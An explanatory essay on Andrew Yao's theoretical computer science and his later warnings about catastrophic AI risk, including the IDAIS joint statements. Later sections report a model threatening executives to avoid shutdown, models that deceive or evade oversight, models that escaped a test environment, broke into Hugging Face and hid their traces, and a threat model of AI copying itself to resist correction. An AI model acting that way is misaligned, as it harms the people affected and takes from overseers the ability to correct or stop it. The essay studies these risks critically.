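# Andrew Chi-Chih Yao's path from theoretical computer science to warnings about catastrophic AI risk

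## Yao's theoretical work and his position in Chinese computer science

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, born 1946) is a Chinese computer scientist known for his work on the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. He won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and has taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2004. Since 2023 he has also been one of the best-known scientists in China to warn that advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause mass harm. His theoretical work came decades before these warnings and was not about AI, but it is relevant to them because he made his name by proving results about worst cases, and because the institutions he later built at Tsinghua now train people who develop AI.

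Yao grew up in Hong Kong and Taiwan, studied physics at National Taiwan University, and earned a physics doctorate at Harvard in 1972 under Sheldon Glashow, who later won a Nobel Prize. The next year his wife Frances, then a doctoral student at MIT, introduced him to algorithms, and he read a draft of the third volume of Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. In his Kyoto Prize lecture, *A Journey Through Computer Science*, Yao (2022) described what followed as an obsession. He gave up a postdoctoral job in physics and became a student again. He finished his second doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1975, after two years, according to the university's *Andrew Chi-chih Yao*. He then held posts at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley before spending eighteen years at Princeton.

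The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Yao the Turing Award for his work on the theory of pseudorandom numbers, cryptography and communication complexity. The result that he says has a special place in his heart predates most of that work and is the easiest introduction to how he thinks.

### The minimax principle

In the mid-1970s computer scientists were getting striking results from randomised algorithms, which make random choices as they run. An opponent who knows the program still cannot predict what it will do next, and so finds it harder to prepare an input that defeats it. But researchers lacked a way to establish the limits of such programs. A single input can be enough to show that a fixed procedure is slow, but showing that every possible randomised procedure is slow on some input requires reasoning about every way of mixing procedures together, which looks hopeless.

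Yao's answer, in a 1977 paper, was to treat the matter as a game between the algorithm and the data. One player picks a procedure, the other picks an input, and the first pays the cost. A randomised algorithm is then a random choice among deterministic procedures (those that toss no coins), and the opponent can reply with a random choice among inputs. This gives what computer scientists now call Yao's minimax principle: the worst-case expected cost of any randomised algorithm is at least the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm on any chosen distribution of inputs. As a formula,

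$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}\,[c(R,x)] \;\ge\; \min_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[c(A,x)]$$

where $R$ is any randomised algorithm, $x$ an input, $D$ any probability distribution over inputs, $A$ any deterministic algorithm, and $c$ the cost, such as the number of steps.

The proof of this inequality takes two steps. First, the cost of $R$ on its worst input is at least its average cost over inputs from $D$, since a maximum is never below an average. Second, that average is itself an average over the deterministic procedures that the coin tosses choose among, and the best of these procedures costs no more than their average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, shows that if there are finitely many procedures and inputs, the two sides are equal for the best $R$ and the hardest $D$. In that case, some distribution of inputs gives a lower bound equal to the true limit on randomised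 algorithms.

A small example shows how the principle works. Someone has hidden a prize in one of three boxes, and a searcher opens boxes until the prize is found. Let $D$ put the prize in each box with probability one third. Any fixed order that never repeats a box then finds the prize at the first, second or third opening with equal probability, for an average of (1+2+3)/3 = 2 openings, and an order that repeats a box does worse. By the principle, no randomised method can guarantee an expected number of openings below 2. Opening the boxes in random order achieves this bound, since it takes 2 openings on average wherever the prize is, whereas a fixed order takes 3 if the prize is in the last box.

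Most of the difficulty in practice is in choosing the distribution $D$, and a good choice for one question may be useless for a closely related one. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, pointed out that a distribution that makes a problem hard at one error rate can make it trivial at another. They proved a stronger theorem for functions with a yes-or-no answer, which guarantees a single distribution that is hard at every error rate.

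### Communication, randomness and the two millionaires

In 1979 Yao asked how many bits two people must exchange to compute something that depends on data each of them holds, a quantity now known as communication complexity. Learning whether the sum of two n-bit numbers is even takes two bits, but finding out which number is larger without using randomness takes about n bits, as many as sending one of the numbers in full.

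His 1982 work on pseudorandomness concerned programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random. Before Yao, according to the ACM's announcement, *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001), the quality of such a generator was "an empirical opinion". He replaced the opinion with a definition: a generator is good if no test that runs in polynomial time can tell its output from true coin tosses. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual meaning of "efficient" in this field.)

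Yao's definition requires a pseudorandom generator to pass every efficient statistical test, including those that nobody has invented yet. Checking it against twenty known tests is therefore not enough. Modern cryptography defines security in the same way. Designers ask for a scheme that no efficient adversary can break, except with a negligible chance of success, rather than one that resists a list of expected attacks. They usually argue that a scheme is secure by showing that anyone who broke it could also solve some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

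The best-known case is the puzzle that opens *Protocols for Secure Computations*, another of Yao's 1982 papers. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth, and they have no trusted third party to compare the figures for them. Yao noted in his Kyoto lecture that this is provably impossible under the older standard of Claude Shannon's information theory, which puts no limit on an adversary's computing power. He solved the problem by assuming that the adversary can do only a reasonable amount of calculation.

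In his first protocol, Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has published a one-way function, which anyone can compute but only she can reverse.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, applies Alice's function to it, and gets k. He sends her k − j + 1.
2. Alice takes that number and the nine that follow it, and reverses her function on all ten. The j-th result is Bob's x, but she has no means of knowing which of the ten that is.
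3. She replaces each result by its remainder after division by a random prime, choosing the prime so that the remainders are well separated. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
4. Bob looks only at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of his own x, Alice had left it alone, so i is at least j. If it is off by one, Bob is richer. He tells Alice which.

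Suppose Alice has 7 million and Bob has 4 million. Bob checks the fourth entry, finds it unchanged, and knows that Alice has at least as much as he does. If Alice had only 3 million, the fourth entry would be off by one. Bob learns nothing from the other nine entries in either case, because he does not know their values before Alice added 1 to some of them. Alice has seen only one number from Bob, and it is equally compatible with all ten values of j.

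Yao saw a gap in this informal argument. Bob could go home, run random numbers through Alice's public function, and might find one that reveals another entry. The formal definition therefore has to cover what the two can work out afterwards as well as what they see during the exchange. If Alice has 7 million and an honest run shows that she is at least as rich as Bob, she should consider the values from 1 to 7 million almost equally likely for his fortune. Further calculation within a polynomial limit should not change that estimate, except with some small probability fixed in advance. The same must hold for Bob. Yao stated a theorem that such a protocol exists for any function of the two inputs and any choice of the small error terms.

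The same paper shows that if a circuit of modest size can compute the function, the private version needs communication roughly in proportion to the circuit's size. For a function picked at random, the private version needs exponentially many bits, although n bits would be enough without privacy. Another theorem shows that the chance of undetected cheating can be made as small as one likes, but no protocol can stop Alice from behaving throughout as if she had a different fortune. The paper also shows that people who distrust one another cannot, with any finite amount of communication, jointly toss a coin that lands heads with probability exactly 1/e and keeps that probability if one of them cheats.

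Yao's later technique for such problems, the "garbled circuit", became a foundation of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on their combined data without revealing their own data to each other. In the Kyoto lecture, he called such computation "nearly feasible" in practice and named finance, data trading and joint drug discovery as uses.

### Theoretical guarantees

The claims about searching boxes and comparing fortunes have the same form. The shuffled search takes 2 openings on average, whatever the hiding place, and the protocol reveals nothing beyond the answer, except with a small, stated probability, for every pair of fortunes and every calculation within the limit. Each claim is backed by a *theoretical guarantee*, a mathematical proof that an algorithm or protocol behaves as specified under stated assumptions. Yao's proofs typically cover the worst case,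 so they also hold for inputs that an attacker would choose or that no tester thought of.

A mathematical guarantee is useful only to the extent that its assumptions match the real world and someone can specify exactly what the system is supposed to do. Yao's 1982 theorem treats Alice's one-way function as an ideal random one. Real systems use a concrete function instead, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. An attacker who found a fast way to reverse the function would break the system without refuting the theorem. Alice could also lie about her fortune without contradicting the proof, because honesty isn't part of what the theorem guarantees.

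Machine learning has developed largely without such proofs. Developers train a system, test it on examples it has not seen, and count the errors. This is closer to the "empirical opinion" that Yao had replaced in the study of random numbers. In the Kyoto lecture he admired AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and said the reason for such success was "still mysterious". He was describing an interesting open field, though the lack of guarantees for AI later became part of his case for caution.

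### The institutions he built in China

Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 to teach undergraduates as well as to do research. In 2005 he founded an elite computer science programme there, now known as the Yao Class. Tsinghua University's *About Yao Class* gives the programme's aim as producing graduates who match those of MIT and Stanford. An institute for theoretical computer science followed in 2007, and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) in 2011. IIIS houses the Yao Class and a centre for quantum information, and Yao has been its dean from the start.

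Yao moved into AI later, and quickly. Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, an official biography, dates his second elite undergraduate programme, the Zhi Class for AI, to 2019. Between 2018 and 2020 he also set up four research institutes outside the university's own departments, in Nanjing, Xi'an, Beijing and Shanghai. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute bears his given name. In April 2024 Tsinghua opened a College of AI with Yao as dean. A year later, Yao (2025) told students in *Message From Dean* that the college had hired ten full-time professors and planned to have fifty within five years. He wanted China to be able to train its best researchers well enough at home that they would see no need to go elsewhere. He said the college would "also pay attention" to the emerging fields of AI security and governance, which he mentioned after new algorithms, robotics and computing hardware.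 Tsinghua University also lists AI safety theory among the college's future subjects, alongside the development of large foundation models.

The careers of Yao's students are a better measure of his influence than Tsinghua's promotional pages about its most famous computer scientist. By January 2024, Tsinghua University counted more than 600 undergraduates and 167 doctoral graduates from IIIS, with over 60 alumni teaching at universities abroad. A 2022 South China Morning Post profile, *China's AI ambitions are being propelled...*, linked his former students to start-ups with a combined peak value above 12 billion US dollars, including Megvii, known for image recognition, and Pony.ai, which makes self-driving cars. Graduates advise one another's companies and hire from the same pool. The founder of one graphics start-up told reporters that Yao Class alumni at Megvii and Pony.ai had advised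 him when he set it up.

In 2019, Yao urged China to "take a step ahead of others" in AI talent and research, and he is chief editor of a high-school AI textbook introduced in 2020. In *China's First Turing Award Winner Starts Fund to Invest in AI, Blockchain*, Liao (2020) relayed a report from unnamed insiders that Yao would form a venture fund for young AI and blockchain companies, with a first phase of at least $500 million.

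Yao trains people who build AI and does some of that work himself. The recent publications in his official CV, Tsinghua University's *姚期智*, include papers on methods for getting large language models to reason in steps, selecting mathematical training text, and proving theorems by machine. One is titled "Meta Prompting for AGI Systems", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The CV also lists a 2024 article in *Science*, written with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, on managing extreme risks from AI.

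## When Yao began to warn about AI, and the argument he makes

Yao's earliest clear and firmly dated warning about advanced AI comes from 10 June 2023, when he discussed AI safety with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He may have given an earlier warning in a talk in Chinese. It is also unclear what changed. Yao may have once thought that advanced AI would be safe and then reversed his view. He may have worried for years and only then said so in public. Or his view may have stayed much the same while he began to stress a different part of it.

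Yao stayed enthusiastic about AI after he began to warn about it, so a reversal of his views is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. He was certainly enthusiastic before 2023. In 2019 he urged China to get ahead in AI, and in his Kyoto lecture he treated AlphaGo's unexplained success as an attractive open problem. The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China's AI ambitions* (2022) introduced him as one of the field's most influential figures. Two years later, TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) also described him as a leading voice on AI safety, worried about systems that might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people make weapons of mass destruction. He became dean of Tsinghua's College of AI in April 2024. In November 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), he told a conference that working scientists needed to grasp the rise of AI in research and combine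 it with their traditional methods.

By 2025 Yao was citing the lack of theory that had intrigued him in AlphaGo as a reason for stronger safety governance. That looks like a change of emphasis, but he does not say in his reported talks when he began to worry, so he may have had private concerns before 2023.

### What Yao said between 2023 and 2026

In the dialogue with Russell, Yao seemed more worried about people than about machines. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports his view that humanity has to solve its own problems before it considers how to control AI. He asked how to prevent people from building powerful machines and sacrificing others to their personal goals. Machines might try to change human behaviour, he said, or more precisely, "the owners of machines may want to change the behavior of others" and may hide that intention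 inside complicated programs. He thought there was still time to agree on how to govern AGI before anyone built it and before an arms race began. Four months later, he and Russell helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

By July 2024 Yao was warning that AI could become powerful enough to threaten human existence. On a panel at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he named this as one of three kinds of risk, according to Xinmin Evening News (2024). The other two were that AI enlarges the existing risks of the internet and that it can disrupt society, for example by causing unemployment. "As scientists", he said, he and his colleagues cared more about the enlarged technical risks and the threat to existence. His example of a technical risk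 was data management, which is already difficult and which he thought AI would make a hundred times harder. TMTPOST's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* adds that he cited Alan Turing's idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power.

In a June 2025 speech, Yao said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that warns about superhuman AI. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) relays his example of a model that tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening internal emails to company executives.

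A month later he gave the shortest version of his case in an interview at WAIC. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AGI was arriving faster than people had expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, had no theoretical guarantees. He also said that people around the world could live better lives if safety governance was done well.

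His reported talks at WAIC in July 2026 were mostly about AI as a scientist. On 18 July he appeared with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography, and predicted that AI in five years would be entirely different from today's. China Newsweek (2026) headlined its account *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning"), but the warning was about careers. Yao expected AI to keep raising the standard for publishable research, and said that even MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the front only if their people adapted quickly. The important question for him was how people and AI could form a better team.

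The next day he gave a lecture on the power and limits of AI. Hu (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, reported him as saying there that clear theoretical boundaries are crucial for building safe and controllable AI governance. He told the audience to treat AI as a partner that makes mistakes, which means people need ways to filter out those mistakes.

### The argument, and how strong its forecast is

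In these talks Yao never sets out his whole case at once. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems more capable than people are coming soon.
2. Nobody can prove how such systems will behave.
3. They may deceive people or resist control, or their owners may misuse them.
4. States therefore need to cooperate before such systems exist.

Yao's forecast relies mainly on other people's opinions. In July 2025 he said that "everyone feels" AGI is coming faster than imagined, in GMT8 Press's wording, and that other experts think it may outsmart people and become hard to control. He gave no date or estimate of his own.

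In 2026 Yao thought AI could already do rigorous theoretical reasoning, and he expected a golden period for AI in science within three to five years. But he also said that AI would not replace an Einstein in the foreseeable future, because current models cannot create concepts or turn a concrete problem into an abstract one. Four months later the mathematician Levent Alpoge presented an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and set off a debate about the future of mathematical discovery. The proof fits Yao's picture of people and AI working as a team, but it also makes the forecast of superhuman systems easier to believe. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau said in Xinhua's *Shing-Tung Yau* (2026) that he was "not at all worried that AI will replace us", though one could agree with him and still worry about controlling AI.

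Yao's lecture also described a limit that no improvement in AI will remove. However much data it has, he said, AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it cannot solve the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But this limit does little to weaken the forecast, because people following any mechanical procedure can't solve the problem either, and a machine that can't solve it could still outdo people at every task they can perform.

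### What follows from missing proofs

The halting problem matters more for the claim that nobody can prove how AI will behave. Turing proved that no program can always determine whether a program will stop on a given input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's text, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input, then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

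A similar argument rules out a perfect safety checker, one that could tell whether any given program will ever take some forbidden action. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and takes the forbidden action only after P has finished. The new program takes that action if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

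This does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Yao could prove things about his protocol for the two millionaires because he designed it for that purpose. But developers train large neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and nobody has a precise definition of "harm" that a proof could use. Developers also can't test every input, because a model that accepts 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs. So the lack of guarantees that Yao complains about reflects current knowledge, and researchers might find guarantees for particular systems.

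A missing proof may not mean danger. Most ordinary software has no proof of correctness, and engineers build safe bridges and aeroplanes without a theorem that covers every possible event. They rely on margins, tests and inquiries after accidents. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), the Chinese scientist Gong Ke says that people cannot demand absolute safety from AI and stand still until they get it. He wants governance that adapts quickly and engineers who build ethical rules into their designs. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that several scholars at a Beijing forum in July 2026 said absolute safety is hard to achieve and the aim should be to reduce risk as far as possible.

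This objection is right that "unproven" doesn't mean "dangerous", but it is less convincing as a reason for comfort. Russell answered in the 2023 dialogue that aircraft designers understand how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, whereas nobody can connect what happens inside a large language model to the properties people want from it. Tests are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise them, because it might behave better while being tested. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Beijing forum, said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and had seen fewer than 30 of them in current large models. He took this to mean that many risks are still hidden, but it could also mean that some of those behaviours will never appear.

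Proofs can still help if they cover something other than the AI. In the 2026 lecture Yao pointed to ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme whose security proof covers attacks by AI as well as by other programs. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would break the scheme. His other example was quantum key distribution, which protects a secret key using the laws of physics, so its security does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. Engineers could use such methods to protect data from an AI even if nobody can prove how the AI itself will behave. The proofs would not cover stolen passwords or faulty equipment.

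### Deception, loss of control and misuse

Yao's claim about deception in June 2025 was much stronger than his example. He said that sufficiently intelligent models *will* deceive people, but his example was one model that made threats in one situation. The example resembles a test that the AI company Anthropic had published that spring, set in a fictional company with invented staff and emails. A staged test like this can show that a model is capable of threats or deceit in circumstances that encourage them, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. A critic can also reply that the testers wrote a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step.

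In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the evidence for catastrophic risks "still inconclusive", though growing. They noted developers' reports of models that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values, or got around oversight.

Since then, AI systems have caused trouble outside the laboratory. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had gone out of control during an internal evaluation. They escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Fang Shimin (2026) wrote in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* that the attacker deleted its traces and that OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face. According to Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*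 (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its newest model by 1 October, after agents used a flaw to get around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

These incidents make it hard to say that AI resists control only in invented stories. They fall short of full loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. OpenAI could still halt its training run. The incidents also do not establish that a model had lasting aims of its own, which the most alarming versions of the argument require. However, Fang says the victim found the July intrusion before the developer did, which is less reassuring.

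Fang thinks that extinction by superintelligence is science fiction, but he expects serious accidents to become more likely as AI gains the ability to program and improve itself. If he is right, much of Yao's concern is still justified even if the forecast of superhuman systems is wrong. Fang reports that the head of Hugging Face thinks the danger is exaggerated. He compared AI developers who warn about AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.

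Yao's older worry about the owners of machines would apply even if AI were neither superhuman nor deceitful. Better proofs wouldn't remove it either, because a system proven to always obey its owner would give a malicious owner a more reliable tool. This may be why Yao began with people's own problems in 2023, although he did not state the connection.

### Reddy's reply

Raj Reddy, another Turing Award winner, answered Yao on the 2024 panel. He said that new technologies always bring problems along with opportunities, and that fear of the harm should not stop progress. He preferred to focus on productivity. TMTPOST reported him as saying that world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if AI made everyone ten times as efficient.

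The figure only illustrates what is at stake, since it simply multiplies today's output by ten, and it doesn't contradict any of Yao's premises. In these talks Yao did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, and the better life he offers everyone depends on good governance. They disagree about where researchers should put their effort. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave Yao some support at the same conference when he said that only 1% of the world's resources went into safety or into alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. Reddy made a point that is harder for Yao to answer when he said that everyone worries about AI safety but nobody has a clear answer about what research and investment it needs. In his interviews, Yao says much more about why governance is urgent than about what it should consist of.

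### Whether rivals can cooperate

At the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, Yao and other scientists said that an AI failure in one country could harm people everywhere, and that states can cooperate even in tense times, according to Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024). The case for cooperation depends on the first claim, because if the harm stayed within one country, each state could regulate its own developers instead.

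Some signs suggest that they are right. MIRI's memo collects several, including a November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control and for a global framework based on consensus. These show a willingness to talk, but the nuclear agreement is narrow and does not require either country to slow its AI research or open its laboratories to inspectors. Singer and colleagues listed reasons for doubt on both sides, including the American administration's preference for AI's opportunities over its risks and the Chinese leadership's immediate interest in economic growth.

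An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, contrasts AI with climate change, where negotiators have measurable indicators and a fairly solid scientific consensus. Governments do not agree on whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something nobody has thought of yet. Each can then define the risk to suit its own position, and assessment becomes "strategic gamesmanship". Yao's cryptography shows that people who distrust each other can safely compute an answer together, but they first have to agree on exactly what to compute, and governments have not yet reached that agreement about AI risk.

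Timing is another problem. Yao wanted consensus before an arms race began, but in the same dialogue Russell said that technology companies were already competing with little restraint and had declared that they would not stop. If so, time for reaching that consensus was already running out, and an agreement between states would also have to bind the companies. This competition makes cooperation harder, though it also gives states more reason to try.

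### The reasons Yao gives for speaking

Yao's stated reasons are about the state of the technology and the duties of scientists. In 2023 he cited the window before AGI and an arms race. In 2024 he spoke as a scientist about the risks he thought scientists should care about most, and said that addressing them would also take governments, lawyers, economists and people from every industry. In 2025 he cited the speed of progress and the lack of guarantees. He also gave a local reason, telling Jin that Shanghai had the timing, location and people to become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

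In these talks, Yao names no event or system that led him to speak in 2023. He also does not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or how he weighs his warnings against his own work on making language models more capable.

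## The joint statements Yao helped to produce, and what they ask for

Yao's talks contain few proposals for governing AI, but he has put his name to joint texts that contain many. The most important are the five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the *Science* paper on extreme risks. These texts are good evidence of what Yao was willing to accept, but weak evidence of what he would have written alone, because the published statements don't show who proposed which sentence.

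### How the dialogues work

Yao convened the first dialogue with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio is a Canadian pioneer of neural networks. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

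Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop that meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, according to the research non-profit FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and was independent by May 2025, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It often works with a local partner. In Shanghai in 2025, one of its two hosting partners was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao, one of the signatories, is dean.

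The meetings last a few days. In Venice the scientists spent the first day discussing early-warning thresholds, national safety institutes, verification and international governance. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) explains that these discussions became the basis of the statement, which the scientists took to a group of policymakers and other experts the next day. The Beijing meeting followed a similar plan, with senior Chinese officials and chief executives attending on the second day. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though IDAIS, as an organiser, is not a neutral judge of that.

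Some of the signatories work for AI developers. The chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The statements have no legal force and do not bind the signatories' employers. Some of the wording is loose, perhaps because everyone who signs has to agree to it.

### Oxford and the *Science* paper

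In the first statement, Yao and 18 others wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They feared that AI would help terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and that future systems would escape human control. A less common worry of theirs was that even systems that do what their designers intend could weaken existing institutions.

The signatories asked governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make frontier developers submit to outside audits of their security and models. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once, though the signatories did not yet say where the red lines were. They also asked leading developers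 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The shutdown demand looks the hardest to meet, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can keep a copy. In London in 2026, Yao and his co-signatories called such releases irreversible and asked for testing beforehand.

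*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) first appeared as a preprint on 24 October 2023, days after the Oxford meeting, and *Science* published it the following May. It sets out in full an argument that Yao only sketches in his talks. Companies are moving towards systems that act on their own to pursue goals, because such systems are useful and profitable. Nobody knows how to ensure that these systems have the intended goals, so a company might accidentally build one with harmful goals. The system could pursue them by winning people's trust, acquiring resources and influencing decision-makers. It could also copy itself across servers to prevent people from intervening, and they might eventually be unable to correct it.

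This argument depends on a system being able to outmanoeuvre the people watching it. But Bengio and colleagues also describe how people could lose control without the AI scheming. Companies, governments and armies could give it critical roles because it is more efficient, and discover too late that they have little control left.

The paper makes the same budget demand as the Oxford statement, at least one third. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the authors also wanted companies to be legally liable for harms from frontier systems that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The Oxford signatories did not ask for this. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it works less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay for damage on that scale.

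Other measures in the paper include protection for whistle-blowers and access for government evaluators before a system is released. The most useful idea is probably rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. Governments could pass such rules without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

### Red lines in Beijing

In March 2024 the Beijing signatories named the red lines that the Oxford statement had left blank. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

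- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence "unduly";
- substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

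A developer could let its model design a more capable successor without crossing the first line, as long as a person approved and helped. An auditor would struggle to measure "unduly". The line on deception covers only the concealment of other dangers, so it is much narrower than Yao's warning in June 2025 that intelligent models will deceive people. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system can cross them before it has harmed anyone. Forbidding an ability helps with prevention, because testers can look for it before release, but it also makes the lines easy to cross.

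To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted countries to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. International auditors would check each country's rules against global standards, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This threat would be weak against the United States or China, which have huge markets of their own, unless both had already agreed to the standards.

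The signatories say developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance with rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The mention of proofs fits Yao's interests, but no public source links the phrase to him.

### Venice and the problem of checking

Six months later, in Venice, the participants worked out who would do the checking. They called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase the Oxford signatories had also used. Economists use the term for something that benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it, so countries tend to underfund it.

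The scheme in the statement that Safe AI Forum published works roughly like this:

1. Governments and scientists set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer must write a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe.
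3. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A government could forbid further training or release until outside experts approve the safety case.
4. After release, monitoring continues, and automatic checks shut the model down if it operates outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

The signatories justified this by saying that testing provides only a rough understanding of a model, which is close to Yao's own complaint about missing guarantees. But they also wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not exist yet. If so, no developer could honestly write a convincing safety case for the most advanced systems, and the scheme would amount to a pause until research caught up. The signatories did not state this consequence, and some might have objected to it.

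They also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, with agreed procedures for reporting incidents and plans for emergencies. In the longer term, states would create a regime to prevent anyone from developing models that pose a global catastrophic risk.

All this requires countries to verify what others are doing without learning their secrets. The problem resembles that of Yao's two millionaires. A government might want to know whether a rival's training run stayed within an agreed limit, and the rival might be willing to prove that it did but not to reveal how its model works. Cryptography can keep the data private, but it can't stop a party from entering false data. So verification also needs some way to check the data against the physical world, and the signatories suggested independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips.

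### Shanghai and present-day deception

The fourth meeting, in July 2025, was about deception and loss of control. The signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, noted in its *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier IDAIS texts had treated the risks as largely in the future. The claim about "propensity" is bolder than the one about "capability", because case studies are better evidence of a system's capabilities than of its tendencies.

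The signatories repeated much of what the Beijing and Venice statements had asked for: thorough evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that other countries can verify. They gave more weight to "safe-by-design" research, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start rather than adding safeguards later. This is close to Yao's wish for theoretical guarantees, although a safer design need not come with a proof.

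The scientists again presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. That month, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI found no mention in the official account of which safety risks they discussed.

### London and its forecast

In April 2026 the participants met at the Royal Society in London and turned to the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao signed it. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. They also wrote that in two years such systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level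 experts in biology to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting.

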